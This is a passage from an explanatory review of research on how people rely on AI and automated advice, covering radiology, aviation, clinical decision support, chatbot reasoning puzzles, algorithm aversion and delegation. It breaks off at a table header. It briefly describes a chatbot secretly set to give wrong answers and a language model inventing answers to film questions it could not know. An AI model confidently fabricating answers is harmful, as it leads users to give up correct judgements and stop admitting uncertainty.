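Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own can send a radiologist the wrong way. Suppose a condition appears in 15% of X-rays, a radiologist notices a suspicious patch, and the AI gives a probability of 30%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would become more concerned, because 30% is twice the usual rate. But the AI's estimate already takes the patch into account, and if it normally gives 60% when such a patch is a sign of disease, 30% is a reason for less concern.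 By the researchers' estimates, ignoring the overlap and accounting for it pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases the AI's advice made radiologists less accurate. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this harm, because a radiologist who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, allowing for the cost of a radiologist's time. If missing a disease does little harm, the AI should decide almost every case. If it does great harm, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. The radiologist and the AI should rarely decide together, as the model of Amin and colleagues predicts for high overlap.

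This is not an independent test, because Amin and colleagues drew on an earlier version of the same experiment when they chose to model correlation neglect. Their model also assumes that the decision-maker gives the machine the weight its accuracy deserves, but the radiologists gave it too little. In the model, one decision-maker is best for a whole field, whereas the radiologists did better than the AI on images where it was unsure and worse where it was confident. The AI dates from 2019, so a newer one that also reads the clinical history might leave fewer cases to radiologists.

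Correlation neglect may not describe how people use AI advice in general. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI assistant then classified the person as more likely over 21 or more likely under 21, and participants could revise their estimates. People who take agreement as independent confirmation should become more confident when the AI agrees with them. But participants who already put the probability above about 62% hardly changed their estimates, on average, after an "over 21" classification. They changed them most when the AI contradicted an answer they were sure of.

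The kind of model that best fitted the radiologists did worse in this experiment than two others. In one of those two, people keep their belief if it already fits the AI's verdict, and otherwise move part of the way towards the nearest belief that would fit. The participants were not experts and saw a verdict instead of a probability, so radiologists may still double-count in the way that Agarwal and colleagues describe.

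### Does the machine alone win in the end?

Amin and colleagues predict that as machines improve, it will eventually be best to let the machine decide alone, unless people learn to use its advice better. In their model, this happens only because people misuse the advice. A person who allowed correctly for overlap would always add something, so the pair would never do worse than the machine alone.

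The prediction rests on several assumptions:

- The clues are equally informative, with errors that follow a bell curve, and the cost of a mistake grows with its square.
- Overlap stays the same as machines improve, because each new machine draws at random on the same pool of information. New sensors or a change in what doctors pay attention to could alter it.
- People go on treating the machine's answer as independent, however long they work with it.

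The formulas also imply a limit that makes the prediction less sweeping than it sounds. The machine alone beats the pair only if:

λa / h > ½ × [1 + h / (p + a)]

The left side is the share of the person's information that the machine also has, and the right side is always more than half. A machine must therefore have more than half of the person's information before it can do better alone than the pair. If most of what a doctor knows about a patient comes from conversation and examination that the machine has no access to, the pair will do better than even a very strong machine alone, although the doctor still double-counts the shared information. This advantage is less secure for radiologists who share their main evidence with the machine.

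Berger and colleagues looked at three experiments that had recorded each decision in order, and found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had useful signals about when to trust it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that hospital radiologists who used a program to detect blood clots in the lungs disagreed with it much less often as they gained experience, and that the rate then levelled off. They may have learned when the program was right, or stopped checking.

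Later scans were more likely to support radiologists when they had diagnosed a clot that the program missed than when they had dismissed one that it flagged. They may have been better at catching the program's omissions than its false alarms.

Knowing one's own accuracy may help as well. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data on the 227 radiologists, using more of the conditions they had assessed and a simple count of right and wrong answers. On this measure, AI advice raised average accuracy slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more. A one-standard-deviation improvement in this calibration was associated with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the average gain from AI advice.

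The link was weaker in some of Martin's checks, including one with a finer measure of calibration. Nor does it show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would make AI advice more useful to them. Martin's measure also leaves out discrimination, the ability that let Ben keep his seven right answers and take the program's advice on the other three.

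## How often do people follow machines into error?

A machine that improves decisions on average will still sometimes be wrong, and the people relying on it may then make mistakes they would have avoided alone. Aviation psychologists were among the first to measure how often this happens. To reduce human error, airlines had given computers more of the work of flying, and in the 1990s researchers working with NASA began to study the new kinds of error the computers might cause.

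### Cockpits and control rooms

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors, and attributed such errors to automation bias. But pilots also overlook problems without computers, so a missed problem on a simulated flight doesn't show that the automation caused the error.

Skitka's *Automation* compared people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100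 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

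The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it, because it helped them with the events it reported correctly. They followed it even though they estimated that it was right only about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could control by hand or leave to an automatic system. People tended to use the automatic system when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

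In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three ways the choice of whether to defer to a machine can go wrong. They called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", as when workers switch off an alarm because it has given too many false warnings. They used "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who work with the machine.

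Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found automation complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention, as steering did for Skitka's students.

### Doctors and decision support

Doctors also follow wrong advice from software. In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare. Most research showed that decision support software improved performance overall, but when its advice was wrong, it raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if doctors would be wrong in 20 out of 100 cases without the software, they would be wrong in about 25 with its bad advice. Across several medical fields, clinicians changed a right answer to the software's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

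Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people doing a single task as well as in people doing several. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was hard to verify. They also found that few studies had tested whether people made significantly more errors with the machine than without it.

Doctors have harmed real patients by accepting wrong advice from software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed drugs that the patient didn't need.

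*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much higher rates. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
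|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares accuracy under correct and wrong suggestions, with no baseline for radiologists working without suggestions, so the drop combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often for a medical product, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct ones in a row.

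### Recent studies of professionals

Two studies from 2026 recorded what professionals thought before they saw the machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. A common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

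The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 38 of them (7%), they followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side. In 29, they followed it from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it also brought the estimates closer to the true percentages. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when the experts had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown. Both results are possible because an estimate can improve greatly without crossing the threshold, or cross it after a small change for the worse.

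The 7% can't be compared with the 65% in Skitka's experiment, which is a share of the wrong instructions only. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Some of the 38 reversals may also have had causes other than the AI, because people's estimates vary from one session to the next and none of the experts repeated the task without it.

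These reversals occurred 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the resulting estimates were less accurate with it, missing the truth by an average of 27.8 points rather than 19.4. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates overall when they were short of time. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less, which protects them from its mistakes but may also keep them from benefiting when it is right.

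The other study, *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), found that professionals rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. It combined experiments with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. Radiologists looked at knee scans, orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, and others read electrocardiograms or judged three kinds of images from inside the gut. In each setting, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was right about 80% of the time in at least five of the settings.

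Advice raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in the pooled analysis, although the paper's summary gives 2 points. Participants who had the right answer gave it up about one time in six when the AI contradicted it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer nearly twice as often as they switched. The exception was the spinal X-rays, where participants corrected their mistakes more often than they stuck to them.

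Participants changed their minds in 28% of all disagreements, but the figure ranged from 13% for the knee scans to 44% for the spinal X-rays, so no single rate of automation bias applies to doctors in general. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may also have made participants more attached to it. Skitka's students, by contrast, saw the aid's instruction while they were still deciding, as do doctors whose software shows its answer with the scan.

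Cabitza and colleagues also calculated an "appropriate reliance" score, which averaged only 28%, but participants did not necessarily handle the other 72% of cases badly. If a doctor and the AI were both right from the start, the case counted towards the score only if the doctor then became more confident, so a doctor who was already right and completely confident could not add to the score by agreeing with the AI.

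### Reasoning with a chatbot

The machines in these studies produced a warning, a category or a number. Chatbots also give reasons, and people can consult them about almost any question. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how this affects reasoning in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments used seven puzzles from the cognitive reflection test, which, like the bat-and-ball question, bring to mind an obvious but wrong answer.

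In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, while 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

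People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of about 25 points and a loss of about 14. The loss is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%, because people often reach the chatbot's wrong answers by themselves, and many participants who "followed" one would probably have given it anyway.

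Access to the chatbot helped people more than it hurt them, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. With right and wrong answers equally common, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those working alone. If people behaved the same way with a better or worse chatbot, access would improve their results as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time.

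Confidence rose more than accuracy with the chatbot. People who had it were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, against 65.3% for people without it. Confidence exceeded accuracy in both groups, by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the rest, so they seem not to have noticed how often the chatbot had misled them.

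### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave call accepting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender". Someone surrenders in this sense if they paste a question into a chatbot and adopt its answer without thinking about it, and they may come to regard the answer as their own. Shaw and Nave contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it, as when someone works out which sum will answer a question and then uses a calculator.

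Shaw and Nave build the distinction between offloading and surrender into a theory of reasoning. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is artificial reasoning outside the brain. People who offload use System 2 to work with what the AI provides, while people who surrender let the AI's answer replace deliberation. Shaw and Nave see automation bias as narrower than surrender, because it covers particular errors rather than a general readiness to depend on the machine.

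Their experiments don't observe this difference directly, because they measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not how much thought people gave them. When people consulted the chatbot on a puzzle and received a wrong answer, accepting it counted as surrender (73.2% of cases), and rejecting it and solving the puzzle counted as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would therefore count as surrendering. Someone who already knew the right answer before asking would count as offloading.

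People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who got more enjoyment from thinking hard, were less likely to accept them.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot for comparison. The table shows how often people solved this puzzle, and how often those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved the other puzzles.

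| Condition | Without the chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure made people less accurate in every column and worse at correcting the chatbot, but it didn't lead them to consult it more often. Across the experiments, people who received a wrong answer under time pressure rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time. When the chatbot was right, however, people with 30 seconds did far better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot.

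Reward and feedback helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who consulted it rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

The chatbot was also less useful to people who were trying harder. Without reward or feedback, participants overall solved 49.6% of the puzzles when the chatbot was available and 42.4% when it wasn't. With reward and feedback, they solved 63.3% with it available and 64.2% without it. A chatbot that is wrong half the time can help people who would otherwise guess, but it adds little for people who work out the answer themselves.

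Machine errors can also affect people's reasoning in professional work, where, unlike in puzzles, people know the subject and a mistake has consequences. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's mistakes affected doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

People can follow a machine into error without being biased. Fok and Weld pointed out that following a much more reliable adviser is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Someone who does this and can't tell when the adviser is wrong will accept all of its wrong answers, and a researcher would record an over-reliance rate of 100%. Shaw and Nave accept this point and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

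In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), Neville Moray applied a similar argument to people who monitor machines. Operators can't watch every instrument at once, so they should look less often at the parts of a system that rarely fail. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher must therefore work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that the real one looks less often. Moray also described the opposite mistake, scepticism, in which people check a reliable system so often that they neglect other things.

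A simple version of the ideal is to check the machine's answer whenever:

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the machine is wrong and that the check would reveal it, L is the loss the check would then prevent, and c is the time or effort the check takes. Suppose a scanner misreads one invoice in 1,000, a check takes one minute and always finds the mistake, and each missed mistake takes 500 minutes to sort out. Checking saves half a minute per invoice on average but takes a whole minute, so a sensible clerk won't check and will miss every one of the scanner's mistakes. If each missed mistake took 5,000 minutes to sort out, checking would save five minutes per invoice on average, and it would be careless not to check.

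Most of the evidence on automation bias is open to the objection that people who followed wrong advice may have been reasonable to trust the machine. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them good reason to trust the next one. Rosbach and colleagues and Cabitza and colleagues recorded people's first answers, so they could see when someone gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. But whether that switch was unreasonable depends on how reliable the person could expect the machine to be. A comparison group without the machine, such as those in the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed, can show that wrong advice caused errors, but not that people could have used a better rule for when to trust the machine.

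The objection applies least to the students in Skitka's experiment who followed the aid's wrong instructions. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and the map never were, so when the two conflicted, following the aid could not be the more accurate choice. Checking a gauge might have taken attention away from steering, but the attention they saved doesn't seem to have helped, since students with the aid didn't steer significantly better than students without it. They did have little reason to try hard, because they were taking part for course credit. Missing events that the aid failed to report is easier to excuse, because it makes sense to watch the gauges less when an aid reports 94 events out of 100.

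The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues also avoids part of the objection, because the students knew that alerts could be wrong. With a real patient, the harm from overlooking a dangerous drug could far outweigh the effort of a moment's checking. But the patients were fictional, so the students may have checked less than they would have on a ward.

Participants in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments had reason to trust the chatbot, because chatbots can normally solve such puzzles and nobody warned them that the researchers had made this one fail on half of them. The effort of checking is a weaker defence, since some wrong answers take only seconds to test. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, the two together cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle.

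The third experiment provides a better test, because participants in the reward group learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. Those who had followed the chatbot could see when it had been wrong, yet participants still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers it gave them. They had only seven puzzles in which to learn how unreliable it was, and those who consulted it may have been the ones least able to solve the puzzles alone. They also did not accept everything it told them, and they followed right answers more often than wrong ones, 92.2% of the time.

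## When do people keep decisions they should hand over?

People often stick with their own answer when a machine's answer is right, as many of the medical professionals Cabitza and colleagues studied did. Psychologists have suspected this resistance since the 1950s, when experts were sceptical of Meehl's findings about formulas, but for decades the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

### Algorithm aversion

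Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people give up on a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, some saw 15 of the model's, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's, at a dollar for each of ten predictions within five percentiles of the true rank.

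The model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues call this preference for a human forecaster over a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

The same pattern appeared when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's average error was nearly twice the model's. In the smaller of two experiments with this task, however, the effect among people who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance.

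Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model more than seeing their own larger mistakes lowered their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own results made no clear difference to people's confidence in themselves.

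Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people's initial expectations were far too high. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about two.

The model's advantage was also hard to see in the student task. At the rates implied by the payments, the model would succeed two or three times in 15 practice rounds and the participant about twice. This is a weaker excuse in the airline task, where the model was off by about four places on average and people by about eight.

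### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found that people prefer a machine's advice to other people's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds) and let them revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was other people's average estimate. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier guesses.

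On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar for predictions of songs' chart positions (37% versus 21%) and of how much a stranger would like a potential date (38% versus 26%). Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, who predicted on average that people would give more weight to the human advice.

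People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely on it too little. The advice about the man's weight was only a pound off, so participants would have done better to adopt it almost completely. Even those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway toward it.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues didn't show people how accurate the algorithm had been, and Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had seen the model make mistakes. Before seeing those mistakes, their participants had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

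People also defer less when the alternative is their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between advice from an algorithm and from another participant, 75% chose the algorithm. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on a model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although this compares separate experiments. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

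Difficulty affects whether people hand over a decision because it affects how they rate themselves. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues made success easier for some participants by paying them for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants were less likely to choose the model than those who faced stricter rules. They were more confident in their own predictions (3.2 out of 5, against 2.7) but had about the same confidence in the model as the other participants did, even though a looser target makes success easier for the model too.

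People may also resist machines when a case feels personal. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends rather than recommendation software for books, films and jokes. In another study they cite, people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Preferring a friend's advice can be sensible, since a friend may have information about a person's taste that the software lacks. The dating experiment doesn't contradict these findings, because participants were predicting a stranger's taste and had nothing personal at stake.

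Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants rated people better than the model at treating each student as an individual, but didn't think people had this advantage with American states. In both tasks, though, participants became less willing to use the model after seeing its mistakes.

Experts may be especially reluctant to take a machine's advice. In the last experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

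### Handing over the wrong cases

People can be willing to use a machine and still keep the wrong decisions. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, asked people to sort pictures of animals and everyday objects into ten categories. People could classify each picture themselves or delegate it to an image-recognition program without seeing its answer. In another version, the program decided which pictures to pass to people, using the score it gives each category as an estimate of how likely that category is to be right.

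People and the program together did better than the program alone only when the program did the delegating, and then even people who were poor at the task helped. When people did the delegating, they chose badly. Fügener and colleagues taught them to keep a picture if they were certain of the answer and delegate it otherwise, but they improved only slightly. They followed the rule diligently and showed little or no aversion to the program. The rule helped little because their certainty was a poor guide to which pictures they would get right.

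The program can gain from a weaker partner. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, it gets 76 of 80 right when its score is high and 10 of 20 right when its score is low, for a total of 86. If it passes the 20 low-scoring pictures to a person who gets 12 of them right, the total rises to 88. Now suppose a better person, who is right on 80% of all pictures, does the delegating and keeps the ones they feel surest about. The total will fall unless they are more accurate on these than on the rest.

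The program may have rated its own answers with unusual accuracy because it was trained on the image database that the pictures came from. Its scores might be less useful for unfamiliar kinds of picture.

### Overestimating oneself

If people keep too many decisions because they overrate themselves, those who overrate themselves most should reject the most good advice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with four possible answers. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right on four of the first six questions, after which participants estimated how many of their six final answers were right.

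People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their score accurately. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate group. They also got fewer final answers right, 45% compared with 61%.

This doesn't show that overconfidence made people reject good advice, because rejecting good advice can itself turn an accurate estimate into an overestimate. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One accepts two pieces of correct advice and gets four, while the other rejects them and gets two. Only the second person has overestimated, though both started out equally confident. Measuring self-confidence before giving the advice would avoid this problem.

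He and colleagues also gave some participants a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among people who had misjudged their score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. Those who had overestimated then accepted correct advice somewhat more often, though the change did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Among those who had underestimated, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

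Regression to the mean could explain part of both changes, since the two groups' scores would tend to move closer together on the next six questions even without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

### Can explanations correct self-confidence?

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on whether explaining how an AI system works can improve people's judgement of themselves. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats and could delegate any of them to an AI system without seeing its prediction. Some agents first saw charts showing how each feature, such as living space or year of construction, affected the system's predictions on average. In the second experiment, finance and insurance workers did the same with 30 loans, predicting whether each borrower had repaid.

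| | Agents, no explanation | Agents, explanation | Finance workers, no explanation | Finance workers, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy minus actual accuracy | 43 points | 29 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| Share of cases delegated | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Result after delegation | Average error of €335,000 | Average error of €184,000 | 63.2% correct | 66.0% correct |

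Before the explanation, the agents expected more than half of their predictions to come within 10% of the listing price, but only about one in ten did. Seeing the charts lowered their confidence without clearly improving their own predictions. It didn't significantly change how accurate they thought the AI was, so they seem to have delegated more partly because they trusted themselves less. They still priced too many flats themselves, since letting the AI price all of them would have reduced the average error to €114,000.

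Without the explanation, the agents kept 59% of the flats, even though on average they expected the AI to be about 16 percentage points more accurate than they were. Aversion to the AI is not enough to explain this. The researchers suggest that people decide mainly by asking whether they can do the task themselves, rather than by comparing themselves with the machine.

The loan experiment also measured discrimination, by comparing people's confidence on easier and harder loans. In an earlier test, other people had been right on 80.5% of the easier loans and 46.2% of the harder ones. Without an explanation, finance workers were almost as confident about the harder loans (67.5%) as the easier ones (69.8%). With an explanation, their confidence fell to 61.0% for the harder loans and 66.2% for the easier ones. The gap in confidence more than doubled to about 5 points, still far smaller than the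 34-point gap in accuracy. The explanation also made people more underconfident about the easier loans, which could lead them to delegate decisions they should keep.

Confidence fell mainly among people who felt that the AI's way of predicting differed from their own. The charts may therefore help people notice gaps in their understanding, as being asked to explain a lock or a zip does. But if the AI had learned a false pattern, the charts could make people lose confidence in a sound method.

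### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

People who know a subject well and want to win can use a machine's advice far better than participants in most experiments. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, each working with two AI systems in every game. On one type of question, the team first agreed on an answer, then saw both systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final ones 81.7%. Even someone who always knew which of the two systems to follow would have been right only 77.6% of the time.

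When a team was wrong and at least one system was right, the team kept its own answer 3.9% of the time, and when a team was right at first, it switched to a wrong answer 1.7% of the time. Among the 1,440 decisions, there were at most about 30 errors of the first kind and 10 of the second, so the difference between the rates is based on few cases. The 3.9% also excludes teams that switched from one wrong answer to another.

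Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one system gave the same wrong answer as the team. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, but a team may be behaving sensibly when it keeps an answer that one of two systems supports. The figure counts only cases in which the team was wrong, and the same habit would also help teams keep right answers when one system disagreed. A system's agreement is weaker evidence, though, if it tends to make the same mistakes as the team.

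In another part of the game, the AI systems could answer on their own, but a team could stop one of its systems from answering by "muting" it. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Muting was often a good decision, since eight of the nine teams scored more points on average than they would have with their systems left active.

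But the teams were poor at choosing when to mute a system. In 73% of cases they muted it too late, after it might already have lost them points. In 18% they muted it too early, by about ten questions on average in a 20-question game, and missed the points it would have won.

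## What does relying on AI do to self-knowledge and skill?

The quiz teams muted an AI system when they thought they could do better without it. To make that choice well, people need an accurate sense of what they know, and using a machine can distort that sense. A fluent answer can make people confident about things they don't know. Over time, relying on a machine may also weaken the skills they are trying to judge.

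### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Most experiments on AI advice count answers as right or wrong, although people can often suspend judgement instead. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people do so. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also get advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model would tend to make something up, and its answers were almost always wrong.

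In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded from it. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The percentages in the table are shares of all six questions.

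| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment rule repeated with each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI advice appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

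Money led people to consult the AI less often when they had the choice, and it increased the number of right answers from those with access to AI. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, and they got fewer questions right despite attempting more. Some participants must therefore have given the model's wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

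Confidence rose sharply, as it did with the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Without AI or money at stake, participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9, but they got 10% right. Average confidence was almost as high with money at stake (73.5).

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer from an AI lowers the confidence people need before they commit to an answer. But people might keep the same standard and feel surer that they have met it. When a right answer wins ten cents and a wrong one loses ten cents, it makes sense to answer if you are more than 50% sure, so someone who is 75% sure should answer. If so, the AI interferes with people's monitoring of what they know, and they then act sensibly on a mistaken result. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

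The researchers also argue that sensible delegation can't explain the results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, so they, like the people in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, may have had good reason to trust its advice.

The model was also weaker than the best available. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. With one of these models, participants would have got right answers to many of the questions they no longer declined. The experiments don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the advice is usually good. That would matter most for a system that is right 95% of the time, because its users would still need to say "I don't know" in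 the other 5% of cases.

### Borrowed confidence

A machine's answer can make people feel surer than their own knowledge justifies. They may overrate the work they do with the machine or what they could do without it. The evidence for the first kind of overrating is much better.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem before answering. They scored about three points higher than people who did the same problems without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. However, they overestimated their score by about four points.

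| | Participants' estimate, out of 20 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
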